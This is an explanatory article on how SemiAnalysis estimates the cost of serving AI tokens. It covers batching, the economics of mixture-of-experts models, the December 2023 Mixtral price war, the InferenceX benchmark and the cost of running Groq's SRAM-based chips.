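# SemiAnalysis on the cost and price of AI tokens: the Mixtral price war, Groq and the margins of model providers

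## How SemiAnalysis calculates the cost of a token

SemiAnalysis is a research firm that covers the semiconductor and AI industries. Its founder, Dylan Patel, built it around a newsletter that now has more than 318,000 subscribers, most of them free. The firm earns most of its revenue by selling data, financial models and consulting to cloud companies, hedge funds, private equity and venture capital firms, and government agencies. Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor* put its expected revenue for 2026 above $100 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, and listed Nvidia among the technology companies that buy its research.

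In December 2023, SemiAnalysis's "Inference Race To The Bottom" argued that companies were losing money selling access to Mixtral, an open model that anyone can download and run. Two months later, "Groq Inference Tokenomics" asked whether the chip maker Groq could serve the same model at a profit on its own very fast hardware. Both analyses depend on an estimate of what a token costs to produce.

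### Why serving many users at once is cheap

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Sellers price tokens by the million and usually charge more for the tokens the model writes than for those the customer sends. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. It usually happens on servers with eight or more GPUs, the processors that run most AI.

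The system handles each request in two phases. During prefill it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for them in the KV cache. During decode it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains why the two phases strain different parts of a chip. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic on the data it loads. Decode has to load the model's weights (the billions of numbers fixed in training) and the conversation's KV cache to do the arithmetic for a single token, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, usually limits decode.

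Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) estimate in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs could in theory send a single user some 3,000 tokens per second from GLM-5, a Chinese open model. The server can read 64 terabytes per second, and writing each token requires reading about 21 gigabytes of weights. Conventional software is much slower because the GPU loses time starting and synchronizing thousands of small programs. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the fastest conventional result in SemiAnalysis's data was 181 tokens per second, on a larger system.

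Reading all those weights for one person is wasteful. Every user of the model needs the same weights, and once the chip has loaded a block of them it can apply that block to one request or to a hundred before moving on. So the system reads the weights once per decode step and gets one token for every request in the batch, the group of requests that it processes together. A rough model of a single step is:

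step time ≈ (weights + batch size × KV cache per request) / memory bandwidth

Suppose that a model has 40 gigabytes of weights, that each request has half a gigabyte of KV cache, and that the server reads 40 terabytes per second. (Half a gigabyte is about what Patel and colleagues give for an 8,192-token prompt on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.) A single user would get at most 990 tokens per second. With 64 requests in the batch, each user would get about 560 and the server would produce about 36,000. With 256, each would get about 240 and the total would reach only 61,000. The gains shrink because the server has to read a separate cache for each request. The caches also take up memory, which limits the batch size.

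Mixtral and most newer large models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, sending it to 8 of 256 experts in each layer. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so the system has to read more of the model as the batch grows. Patel and colleagues found that 50 to 60 percent of the experts in each layer were active at around 32 requests. A provider of such a model therefore needs a larger batch, and so more customers at the same moment, to get the full saving from batching.

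### The formula and its inputs

Once throughput is known, meaning the tokens that a system produces per second for all users together, the rest is division:

cost per million tokens = (hourly system cost × 1,000,000) / (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time in use)

Cost and throughput must refer to the same unit, either one GPU or one whole system. The formula on SemiAnalysis' glossary page *Cost per million tokens* has no separate term for the share of time the GPU is in use. It takes the throughput of a benchmark run and assumes that the GPU sustains it for the full hour.

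| Input | Where SemiAnalysis gets it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost | Its own models of chips, servers and networks | Estimate |
| Cost of capital | Assumption in its ownership model | Estimate |
| GPU rent | Surveys of clouds and their customers | Reported prices |
| Power | Rated power of the components, plus building overhead | Estimate |
| Throughput and speed per user | Benchmark runs on real hardware | Measurement |
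| Share of time in use | No separate term in the published formula | Implicitly 100 percent |

The hourly cost of a GPU depends on whether a company rents or owns it. Renters pay a market price, which SemiAnalysis listed at roughly $2.00 to $2.82 an hour for Nvidia's H100 in March 2026. For owners, the hourly cost is based on the total cost of ownership (TCO), which covers purchase, financing, power, space and operation. SemiAnalysis sells its TCO estimates as the AI Cloud TCO Model. A separate product, the Tokenomics Model, covers the economics of companies that serve AI. In its public benchmark, the firm gives costs for three kinds of operator: very large clouds and leading AI labs that own their chips, smaller specialist clouds that own theirs, and renters on three-year contracts who pay a quarter of the money up front. It assumes that owned chips have a useful life of four years.

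The four-year assumption and the interest rate both matter a good deal. Each $10,000 of purchase price, spread over four years of continuous operation, comes to about $0.29 an hour before interest. If the buyer borrows the money and repays it in equal annual installments, this rises to $0.33 at 6 percent interest and $0.38 at 13 percent. In an early article on GPU clouds, SemiAnalysis used the 13 percent rate and still calculated an all-in cost of $1.525 an hour for the H100, evidently per GPU, even for a "relatively poor" data center operator.

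Electricity is a smaller part of the cost of a token than public debate suggests. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts electricity and data center rent together at under 20 percent of total cost of ownership (TCO). If one GPU produces 20 percent fewer tokens per megawatt than another, total cost therefore differs by less than 4 percent. Most of the cost is the hardware, and much of the hardware's price is the vendor's margin. At the top end that margin reaches 75 percent, which makes the price four times the cost of production. The power estimate is also high, because it adds up the maximum rated draw of each component, and GPUs draw less than that during decode.

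Throughput causes the largest swings in token cost, and many of them come from software. One technique, multi-token prediction, has the model propose several tokens ahead and then check them in a single pass, which saves repeated reading of the weights. On one of Nvidia's GB300 systems running DeepSeek R1 at 150 tokens per second per user, Patel and colleagues found that it cut the cost per million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11, with no change in the hourly cost of the hardware. An estimate of token cost can therefore become outdated within weeks, and a provider with mediocre software may pay many times more per token than a good one on identical machines.

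Which tokens are counted matters almost as much. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that Crusoe, a cloud company, might be paying at most $0.226 per million input tokens to serve DeepSeek R1, and at most $2.955 per million output tokens, about 13 times as much. SemiAnalysis noted that the calculation ignored downtime and underuse. If the GPUs were busy only half the time, the output cost would double to $5.91, more than the $5.40 that Crusoe was charging.

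### Speed for one user against output for all

The batch size a provider chooses determines both the speed and the cost. Larger batches raise throughput but lower interactivity, SemiAnalysis's term for the tokens per second that a single user receives. The firm compares large and small batches to a city bus and a race car, which may cost similar amounts to own, though the bus divides that cost among many more passengers.

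In one configuration that Shan and colleagues describe, raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. They do not attach a price to this example, but the formula supplies one. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, with the GPU always in use:

- At 25 tokens per second per user: $2 × 1,000,000 / (5,900 × 3,600) ≈ $0.09 per million tokens.
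- At 260 tokens per second per user: $2 × 1,000,000 / (200 × 3,600) ≈ $2.78 per million tokens.

Serving tokens ten times faster costs about thirty times as much per token. If the throughput figures include prompt tokens, as the firm's totals often do, these are costs per million prompt and output tokens combined, and a million output tokens alone would cost more. In one example from the same article, TileRT, a program that serves one user at a time, delivered 340 tokens per second from an eight-GPU server. That is at most 43 output tokens per second per GPU, but the published total is 160, so most of that total must be prompt tokens.

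Market prices follow the same curve. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek R1 on B200 GPUs costs about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second per user and about $4 at 125, or seven times the cost for two and a half times the speed. Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 offered roughly the same gain in speed at 6 to 12 times the normal price. Patel and colleagues concede that the two models differ, so the match is suggestive at best. But it does show that a fast, expensive tier doesn't need special chips. Groq instead builds its chips for speed, keeping the model's weights in fast on-chip memory.

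A cost per token therefore means little unless the speed is also given. Two analysts who assume different speeds could calculate costs that differ by a factor of thirty for the same GPU, model and rent, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

### From private estimates to a public benchmark

When SemiAnalysis wrote about Mixtral and Groq, readers had to take its throughput figures largely on trust, since the cost tables were behind a paywall. In October 2025 it released InferenceMAX, an open-source benchmark that measures throughput on real hardware and publishes the results. The first version ran nightly on hundreds of Nvidia and AMD chips. It used three open models (Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B) and three fixed workloads, which represented chat (about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out), reasoning (about 1,000 in and 8,000 out) and summarizing (about 8,000 in and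 1,000 out).

For each combination of chip, model and workload, the benchmark starts a server and sends it a fixed number of simultaneous requests. It records the throughput per GPU and the speed per user, then repeats the run with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or more requests and with different ways of dividing the model among GPUs. Each run gives one point on a chart. SemiAnalysis discards every point that another point beats on both measures and connects the rest to form a Pareto frontier. It then divides the hourly TCO by the throughput at each remaining point to get a curve of cost against speed.

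The firm renamed the benchmark InferenceX in its second version, of February 2026. By then the number of combinations had grown too large for nightly runs, so the firm had switched to running the benchmark whenever a configuration changes. It made a bigger change in August, when it introduced a workload that replays the shape of 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra 2026) argues that fixed prompts no longer resemble most demand, which now comes from software agents that work through long tasks in many steps. The median request in the new workload has about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. Most of the input repeats earlier turns, so the system can fetch it from the KV cache instead of recomputing it.

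The cost of a token can vary severalfold with the workload. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, a public results page, listed Qwen3.5 397B, an open model from Alibaba, on B200 GPUs at 100 tokens per second per user. A million tokens cost $0.044 with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and $0.007 on the agent workload. Both figures use the TCO of a very large cloud, and the page does not specify whether they count all tokens or only some. Cache reuse probably explains much of the gap, since a token the system has already processed costs little to serve again. The two results were 38 and 44 percent lower than those for the same chip in mid-September.

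### How far to trust the results

The throughput half of the calculation is now easier to check than most figures in the economics of AI. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, every point on the charts links to the public run that produced it, including its logs, software versions and exact commands. Anyone with the same hardware can repeat the run. Old results stay in the database, so comparing them with later runs can reveal a fluke.

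The cost half of the calculation is harder to audit. SemiAnalysis' *Total cost of ownership* says that the result "remains a model" and depends on its assumptions, and the firm sells the detailed assumptions as part of a product. Readers who distrust them can enter their own hourly cost on the public site, which mostly solves this problem. Still, a published figure of $0.044 rests partly on modeled costs rather than measurements.

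The benchmark can run only models whose weights are public, but the largest sellers of tokens mostly serve closed models, so SemiAnalysis uses open models as stand-ins. Chen and colleagues chose DeepSeek's model as the closest match to OpenAI's main models of the time in size and memory use. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a proxy for Anthropic's largest model. These may be good guesses, but outsiders cannot verify them. Mixtral needed no stand-in because its weights were public.

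The set workloads also have weaknesses. The fixed-length tests send random tokens with cache reuse switched off, which makes real serving look more expensive than it is. Artificial Analysis, a rival benchmark maker, complained in June 2026 that most hardware tests still worked this way. AgentX largely addresses this complaint, but its sessions all come from SemiAnalysis' own use of one coding tool, and a provider whose customers mostly chat or summarize would see different costs.

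AMD and Nvidia provided GPUs for the first version, and cloud companies including Crusoe, CoreWeave, Oracle and Nebius provided computing time. The chip makers also help write the configurations for their own products. Before the launch, AMD noticed that Nvidia's entry included a warm-up phase, which AMD had not known was allowed. SemiAnalysis blamed its own unclear rules, disallowed warm-up and lengthened the test. Some of the suppliers are also SemiAnalysis customers. Nebius, for instance, commissioned a cost study from SemiAnalysis and reports in *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* that it came out cheapest in all three workloads studied.

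None of this seems to have secured consistently favorable results. At launch, AMD's MI355X beat Nvidia's B200 on cost for gpt-oss 120B at most practical speeds. In November 2026, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici reported in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that Google's TPUv7 chip produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as three Nvidia and AMD chips on one model, when all used the same 8-bit number format. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had praised the benchmark on stage that spring after his chips scored highest on it. Several days later, Patel published a pessimistic note about Nvidia's next chips, according to The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*.

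The vendors' involvement also leads them to compete for better scores. After Google's first agent results, Nvidia had engineers work nights and weekends in response. Much of that work ends up in free software that everyone can use. But the published cost is what a vendor's best engineers can achieve on a tuned system, and an ordinary provider may well pay more.

The share of time that GPUs are in use is even more uncertain, because no benchmark can measure it from outside. Low demand raises costs because GPUs sit idle for part of the day and run smaller batches the rest of the time, which lowers throughput. Mixtral's break-even price in December 2023 depended heavily on how full a provider's batches were, which only the provider knows.

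## The Mixtral price war of December 2023

Willison's *Mixtral of experts* recounts that Mistral AI, a French company, released Mixtral on December 8, 2023 by tweeting a link to an 87-gigabyte download, with no explanation, and published a write-up three days later. That write-up, Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023), reported that the model matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks. The license let anyone sell access to the model, and companies began doing so the same day. Mistral opened its own paid service, described in Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023). Together AI's *Can you feel the MoE?* (2023) announced the cloud company's rival offer at $0.60 per million tokens, to the company's knowledge the lowest price available.

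Mistral charged $0.65 per million input tokens and $1.96 per million output tokens, less than the $1.00 and $2.00 that OpenAI charged for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Inference Race To The Bottom*, call Mistral a price-taker because a newcomer could hardly charge more than the market leader, even though its model cost more to run than OpenAI's. New sellers then appeared every few hours with lower prices. By December 18, when the article came out, the lowest paid price was $0.27 per million output tokens, and OpenRouter was offering the model for free, with limits so strict that Patel and Nishball could barely test it.

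SemiAnalysis concluded that all of these offers were losing money. Startups were spending venture capital in the hope of reaching a profitable volume later, but selling an open model gave them no advantage over anyone who rented GPUs. Unlike its new competitors, OpenAI had enough users to fill very large batches. The free serving software of the time was also poorly optimized, and Mistral had not yet built its own.

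### What two GPUs had to produce

Patel and Nishball also described a case they considered extremely optimistic, in which two H100s cost $1.95 an hour each and run fully loaded around the clock. Even then, they wrote, Mistral "barely squeaks by", and only with quite a large batch. The system costs $3.90 an hour, so if only output tokens bring in revenue, it must produce $3.90 × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × price) tokens per second to break even, where price is in dollars per million tokens.

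| Seller | Input price | Output price | Output tokens per second to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | $0.65 | $1.96 | 550 |
| Fireworks | $0.40 | $1.60 | 680 |
| Together | None listed | $0.60 | 1,810 |
| Perplexity | $0.14 | $0.56 | 1,930 |
| neets.ai | Not given | $0.55 | 1,970 |
| Anyscale | Not given | $0.50 | 2,170 |
| Deepinfra | Not given | $0.27 | 4,010 |

The prices are those in the article, per million tokens. The last column is a reconstruction, as are the other break-even figures below.

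Whether two H100s can produce 4,000 tokens per second depends mainly on how fast they can read the model. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, give its size as 47 billion parameters, of which each token uses 13 billion. At two bytes per parameter the weights take up about 93 gigabytes, too much for one 80-gigabyte H100. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, according to Baseten's *Unlocking the full power of NVIDIA H100 GPUs for ML inference*, so two can read 6.7. The model's dimensions put the KV cache at about 0.13 gigabytes for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. With 64 such conversations in the batch, one decode step takes at least:

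(93.4 + 64 × 0.13) gigabytes / 6,700 gigabytes per second ≈ 0.0152 seconds

That is 66 tokens per second for each user and about 4,200 in total. Deepinfra's price therefore required nearly all the throughput the memory could theoretically deliver at this batch size, and real systems fall well short of that maximum. Mistral's price required about an eighth of the maximum.

Mistral's position looks better here than in the article. If the GPUs achieve 60 percent of their rated bandwidth, which is plausible with good software, a batch of about 13 covers the $3.90. That is not a large batch, so Patel and Nishball must have assumed a lower throughput. They may have allowed for longer conversations or for the time spent reading prompts. They also complain about Nvidia's software for exchanging data between GPUs, which would slow down any two-GPU system.

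### Why a mixture of experts gains less from batching

At batch 64 the GPUs have to read all of Mixtral's weights, although each token uses only about a quarter of them. In every layer, a small network called a router picks two of eight experts for each token. If its choices are even and independent, each expert has a 75 percent chance of not being picked for a given token, and a 0.75^B chance of not being picked for any token in a batch of B. The GPUs must therefore read a share of 1 − 0.75^B of the experts. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the general version of this formula. For Mixtral the share is 25 percent at batch 1, 68 percent at batch 4, 90 percent at batch 8 and 99 percent at batch 16.

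Mixtral gains least from batching when the batch is small. Going from one request to eight raises the weights read per step from 26 to 84 gigabytes, so total output grows only about 2.4-fold. The output of a dense model with 13 billion parameters, which uses all its weights for every token, would grow nearly eightfold. Beyond 16 requests, each step already reads almost all of Mixtral's weights, so further requests add little except KV cache, and Mixtral behaves like a dense model with 47 billion parameters. Going from 16 requests to 64 raises its output 3.7-fold.

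Mistral AI had advertised that Mixtral runs at the speed and cost of a 12.9-billion-parameter model. This is true of the amount of computation and, for a single user, of memory reads, but a provider with a full batch reads 3.6 times as much from memory as it would with a model of that size. Jiang and colleagues are more careful in their paper, writing that the memory needed to serve Mixtral is proportional to its full 47 billion parameters and that mixture-of-experts models are better suited to batched workloads.

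Patel and Nishball call mixture-of-experts models even more bandwidth-intensive than dense ones. This is true relative to the arithmetic the models do, but Mixtral still reads a third less data than Llama 2 70B, the dense model it outperformed. They also gave the extra reading as a main reason why labs could not keep adding experts, but labs did keep adding them, and DeepSeek R1 has 256 per layer. Newer models do need more users before the reading levels off. In the model that *XShare* (2026) examines, a batch of 64 used 95 percent of the experts, while Mixtral reaches 90 percent with a batch of eight.

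### Could anyone make money at these prices?

The article's strongest claim was that at the collapsed prices there was "effectively no scenario" in which a seller could make money, even on two A100s. Patel and Nishball considered the A100 a better choice for Mixtral than its successor, the H100, because it offered about 32 percent more bandwidth per dollar. The table below tests the claim by varying the batch size, the hardware and the share of time the hardware is in use. It assumes conversations of 1,000 tokens, 60 percent of rated bandwidth and no revenue from input. The dollar figures are costs per million output tokens.

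| Batch size | Speed per user on H100s (tokens per second) | H100s, always in use | H100s, in use half the time | A100s, always in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47 | $2.88 | $5.75 | $2.18 |
| 16 | 42 | $1.59 | $3.19 | $1.21 |
| 32 | 41 | $0.82 | $1.64 | $0.62 |
| 64 | 40 | $0.43 | $0.86 | $0.32 |
| 128 | 36 | $0.23 | $0.46 | $0.18 |

To cover its costs at $0.27, a seller would need about 80 simultaneous users on A100s, or well over 100 on H100s, at every hour of the day. On A100s at batch 64, each user would get only about 25 tokens per second, while Patel and Nishball thought most chat users needed at least 40 to 50. "Effectively no scenario" was therefore a fair description of $0.27 for a startup in its first week of selling the model.

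The claim that sellers were losing money was much less fair to those with the highest prices. Fireworks, at $1.60, could break even with 16 users on busy H100s, and Mistral could do so with fewer than 30 even if its GPUs were idle half the time. They would be losing money only if their batches were very small. The article inferred this in Mistral's case from the speed of its service, reasoning that a large batch would have made it slower. But speed is weak evidence of batch size for this model. In the table, each user loses less than a quarter of the speed between batch 8 and batch 128, because the GPUs are already reading nearly all the model's weights at batch 8.

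A second outside estimate was more favorable to the sellers. In *The Four Wars of the AI Stack (Dec 2023 Audio Recap)*, a host of the AI engineering podcast Latent Space put the break-even price at $0.51 per million tokens, or more realistically $0.75. By that estimate, Perplexity was selling at about cost, while Anyscale and Deepinfra were losing money. The host assumed a batch of 16, 100 tokens per second for each user and GPUs in use half the time, which averages 800 tokens per second. At SemiAnalysis's $3.90 an hour, that would cost $1.35 per million tokens. A cost of $0.51 requires a system that costs about $1.47 an hour.

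### The missing input revenue

The most damaging objection came from Together's chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash, who said in Latent Space's *Cloud Intelligence at the speed of 5000 tok/s*, from early 2024, that the analysis had errors and seemed to assume that input tokens were free. He also denied that Together sold at a loss, since "You can't do that for very long." That denial can't be checked, and any chief executive would say the same. On pricing, the record supports Prakash. The SemiAnalysis article lists Together with "no input cost", but Together had quoted a single price per thousand tokens without exempting input.

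Revenue from input tokens can turn a loss into a profit, because prompts take little compute to process. Each prompt token takes about 26 billion arithmetic operations, and two H100s running at half their peak rate can process about 38,000 prompt tokens per second. Suppose a seller charges $0.27 per million tokens for both input and output, and customers send one prompt token for each token they receive. At batch 64 on busy H100s, a million of each costs about $0.46 and brings in $0.54. Without the input revenue, the seller would lose $0.19 on every million output tokens.

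Real prompts are often much longer than their answers. In mid-2024, Nvidia measured Mixtral on two H100s with prompts averaging 573 tokens and answers averaging 50. The pair handled 38.4 requests per second, with each user receiving more than 60 tokens per second. Charging $0.27 per million output tokens would have brought in $1.87 an hour, less than half of the $3.90 hourly cost. Charging the same rate for prompt tokens as well would have brought in about $23 an hour. The test used 8-bit weights and six months of software improvements, so no seller could have matched it in December 2023.

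A 16-bit result from the same year supports the same conclusion. A table on Hugging Face of results from the industry benchmark MLPerf lists 17,453 tokens per second for Mixtral on four H100s. At $1.95 per GPU-hour, that comes to $0.12 per million output tokens, although no user was waiting for an answer in this test. The hardware could therefore be profitable at $0.27 once the software had improved and there was enough work to keep the GPUs busy.

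### The test of Together's service

Patel and Nishball examined Together more closely because they considered it the best of the low-priced services. It was fast and reliable, and it did not secretly alter the model. Over several days, they measured its speed on single requests. They got about 170 tokens per second with a very predictable long text and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at 0, but only about 80 with difficult queries and the temperature at 2.

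A model that writes one token at a time takes about as long to produce a surprising token as an obvious one, so the gap suggested speculative decoding. This works like multi-token prediction, except that a small draft model guesses the tokens and the large model only checks them. Good guesses save passes through the large model, but the work spent on bad ones is wasted. The draft model guesses well when the text is predictable and badly when the large model is choosing words almost at random. The two tests differed in both temperature and difficulty, but both changes should make a draft model's guesses worse, so the inference is sound. Prakash did not confirm it, and said only that Together combined some 50 techniques.

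The article's other conclusion, that Together would be "better off" with A100s, came from SemiAnalysis's cost model and doesn't show which chips Together was using. Without speculative decoding, two A100s could send a single user at most about 160 tokens per second, and two H100s about 260, so the peak of 170 could have come from H100s or from A100s with speculative decoding.

Speculative decoding helps a mixture of experts less than it helps a dense model. The GPUs read all of a dense model's weights in every pass, so checking four tokens takes hardly longer than writing one. In Mixtral, the four tokens may use different experts. By the formula above, they need 68 percent of the experts instead of 25 percent, so the GPUs read 65 gigabytes instead of 26. The pass takes 2.5 times as long and has to yield more than 2.5 tokens to save time. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts*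 (2025) warns that the technique can make such models slower when too few guesses are correct.

That calculation is slightly too pessimistic, partly because neighboring tokens tend to share experts. Jiang and colleagues found that in one of Mixtral's middle layers, consecutive tokens had an expert in common 62 to 67 percent of the time, against 46 percent by chance. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) found that adding up the bytes underestimates how efficient checking is, even when the experts are counted from real text. On a scale where 1 means checking takes no longer than writing one token, the error was 0.06 for Mixtral and 0.37 for Qwen3-235B, a newer model with smaller experts.

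The penalty also shrinks as a service gets busier. *Making Every Verified Token Count* (2026) distinguishes batches where extra tokens bring in new experts from larger batches that already use every expert. Mixtral reaches the second range at around 16 requests. From there, checking guesses adds almost no reading until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Developers have since used the technique to speed up much newer designs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large mixture of experts that comes with its own draft model and decodes 1.9 to 3.0 times faster with it.

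### The charge of careless quantization

Sellers can also cut costs through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits than the 16 Mixtral uses. With 8-bit weights, the GPUs read half as much weight data per step, and the batch-64 break-even price on busy H100s drops from $0.43 to about $0.23. A seller could get below Deepinfra's price this way without finding new customers, and buyers could not easily have told that the model was quantized.

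Patel and Nishball accused some of the cheapest sellers of "half-heartedly quantizing with no care for accuracy". They named no company and gave no test scores, but said the answers were worse than those of the 16-bit model. They said that a model generally needs further training after it is quantized, and that these sellers had not done it. They expected researchers to make 8-bit weights work without loss of quality but doubted that INT4, a 4-bit integer format, would work on very large models.

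The doubt about 4 bits now looks too pessimistic. For a later MLPerf round, Nvidia converted Llama 2 70B to FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, without retraining it. In 2025 AMD ran the same model in FP4 and reported 2.7 times the throughput of its previous chip at 8 bits, with no loss of accuracy. Part of that gain comes from the newer chip. FP4 also differs from INT4, and vendors prepare benchmark entries with great care, which SemiAnalysis accused the cheap sellers of not taking.

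### The revision of February 2024

Two months later SemiAnalysis described the same market in milder terms. In *Groq Inference Tokenomics*, Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote that sellers of the unmodified 16-bit model needed batches of 64 or more to make a profit. They now believed that Mistral, Together and Fireworks were breaking even or making a small profit. The other sellers, they wrote, were either lying about quantization or burning investors' money. Groq had matched the lowest price, $0.27. Patel and Nishball presented the threshold of 64 as a takeaway from the December article but did not mention its claim that every offer was losing money.

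The threshold fits the reconstruction above fairly well. At batch 64 and $0.60 per million output tokens, two H100s break even if they are in use about 71 percent of the time. In March 2024, at a live event recorded by Latent Space, Patel said that most companies serving the model ran it on two GPUs, and that GPU services handled 64 or 128 users at once. If that was typical, many sellers had reached the profitable range. Demand may have grown since December, or the first article may have underestimated the sellers' batch sizes, but the sellers never published the figures needed to tell which.

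Few of them stayed in this market. Anyscale announced in its *Chat* documentation that its shared, pay-per-token service would end on August 1, 2024. Artificial Analysis now tracks only one seller of Mixtral, Amazon, which charges $0.45 per million input tokens, more than Deepinfra once charged for output. The exits are weak evidence that sellers lost money at the 2023 prices, because better open models soon replaced Mixtral and would have taken its customers whatever sellers charged for it.

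## Groq's fast chips and what they cost to run

In February 2024 Groq sold Mixtral at the lowest price of any paid service and ran it several times faster than most rivals. *Groq elevates AI processing speeds with advanced chips* lists the service at 480 tokens per second and $0.27 per million tokens. Groq was trying to raise money at the time, and Patel and Nishball asked whether its costs were low or it was subsidizing the price to create excitement.

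### A chip without external memory

A GPU keeps the model in HBM, a large memory beside the chip, and spends much of decode waiting for data from it. Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), has no external memory and keeps weights, KV cache and intermediate results in 230 megabytes of on-chip SRAM. SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit than HBM, but it is much faster. According to the blog 01.me, one LPU reads its memory at up to 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times the rate of an H100.

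Groq's compiler also fixes the timing of every operation before the program runs, so the chips rarely have to wait for one another. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, explain that Groq used a single level of on-chip memory to keep the timing predictable. In the interview *An endless demand for compute* (2026), Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, explained how fixed timing can work with a mixture of experts, even though the router picks experts while the model is running. The compiler reserves a time slot, and the chip can use it for whichever expert the router picks.

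Each LPU has so little memory that even a medium-sized model needs hundreds of them. Mixtral's 16-bit weights take up 93 gigabytes, which would fill 406 LPUs. Groq used 576, in eight racks of nine servers with eight chips each. Together they hold about 132 gigabytes, which leaves 39 for everything else. Two H100s hold 160 gigabytes, which would leave 67.

Groq accepted contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, and the KV cache for a conversation of that length takes about 4.2 gigabytes. The eight racks had room for nine such conversations, and the two H100s had room for 16. Groq would have needed 18 more LPUs for each additional one, but its racks could have held about 300 conversations of 1,000 tokens each.

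Groq may have had more free memory than this. TinyML's *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU* cites a Groq engineer who said the company's 576-chip demonstration of Llama 2 70B stored the weights at 8 bits. If Groq did the same with Mixtral, about 86 gigabytes were free, but it was not serving the unmodified 16-bit model either.

The system needs several users at once to keep its chips busy. Groq divides the model by layers, so each group of chips processes a few layers and passes the results to the next. A user's token occupies only one group at a time, so the other groups sit idle unless they have other users' tokens to process, and all those users need KV cache. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) describes the same difficulty at Cerebras, whose wafer-sized chip also relies on SRAM.

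### What the parts cost

Patel and Nishball first compared the bill of materials (BOM), which is what the parts cost the maker. Groq used an old 14-nanometer process that probably cost less than $6,000 per wafer, while Nvidia paid about $16,000 for a wafer of H100s. Nvidia also paid about $1,150 for each H100's HBM, plus the advanced packaging that connects it to the chip. Groq needed neither, but it paid a hefty margin to Marvell, which handled the chip's physical design. Groq's design also made defective chips harder to salvage. Nvidia switches off about 15 percent of most H100s, so it can still sell a chip with a few faults.

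A standard formula gives about 73 LPUs or 63 H100s per wafer if every chip works. The table is a reconstruction based on those counts and leaves out packaging and Marvell's margin.

| | Groq, 576 LPUs | Eight H100s | Two H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer cost per chip | $82 | $254 | $254 |
| HBM per chip | None | $1,150 | $1,150 |
| Total | $47,300 | $11,200 | $2,800 |

Groq did better than an Nvidia system tuned for speed. Patel and Nishball estimated that eight H100s could send one user up to about 420 tokens per second with speculative decoding. Groq's parts cost about four times as much, so it had to produce more than about 1,800 tokens per second in total to have a lower cost per token. Four users at 480 tokens per second would have been enough. They had heard that Groq was about to start using batches of three, and with several batches moving through the chips at once, it could reach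 that total.

Groq did about ten times worse than an Nvidia system tuned for throughput. By the earlier estimates for Mixtral, two H100s serving 64 to 128 users produce about 2,500 to 4,600 tokens per second. If Groq was ten times worse, its whole system would have produced roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per second. At $0.27 per million tokens, that output would have earned $4 to $8 an hour. The 576 chips have a combined power rating of 124 kilowatts, which costs about $12 an hour at an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Revenue from prompts might have covered the rest of the electricity bill, but it would hardly have paid for eight racks of hardware as well, so the price was probably a subsidy.

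### What the whole system costs

Patel and Nishball then estimated total cost of ownership, adding servers, power and capital. For Nvidia, they priced a server with eight H100s at $350,000, which included Nvidia's large margin, the server maker's margin and fast network cards that this job didn't need. For Groq, they estimated the cost of the chips, packaging, networking, CPUs and memory, with a smaller margin for the manufacturer and no profit for Groq on the hardware. The 576 LPUs came with 144 CPUs and 144 terabytes of ordinary memory, while eight GPUs need only two CPUs. The final results table is behind the paywall.

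Patel and Nishball compared Nvidia's price with Groq's cost, and acknowledged that this might look uneven. They defended it by saying that Groq and its competitors were selling the same service. A company that serves Mixtral on GPUs has to pay Nvidia's margin, while Groq doesn't have to pay its own. The comparison is right for deciding whether Groq could afford to charge $0.27, but it doesn't show which design is cheaper to build. It also favors Groq, as does leaving out what the company spent on developing the chip, which it had to recover somehow.

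They were probably not enough to make it competitive on throughput. At $350,000 per server, two H100s cost $87,500, or about 31 times the cost of their wafers and HBM. Groq's parts cost ten times as much for the same throughput, so to match the H100s, its complete system could cost only about three times as much as its silicon, or $147,000. That comes to about $2,000 for each of its 72 servers, which is less than the cost of the two terabytes of memory in each one, before counting its eight LPUs and two CPUs.

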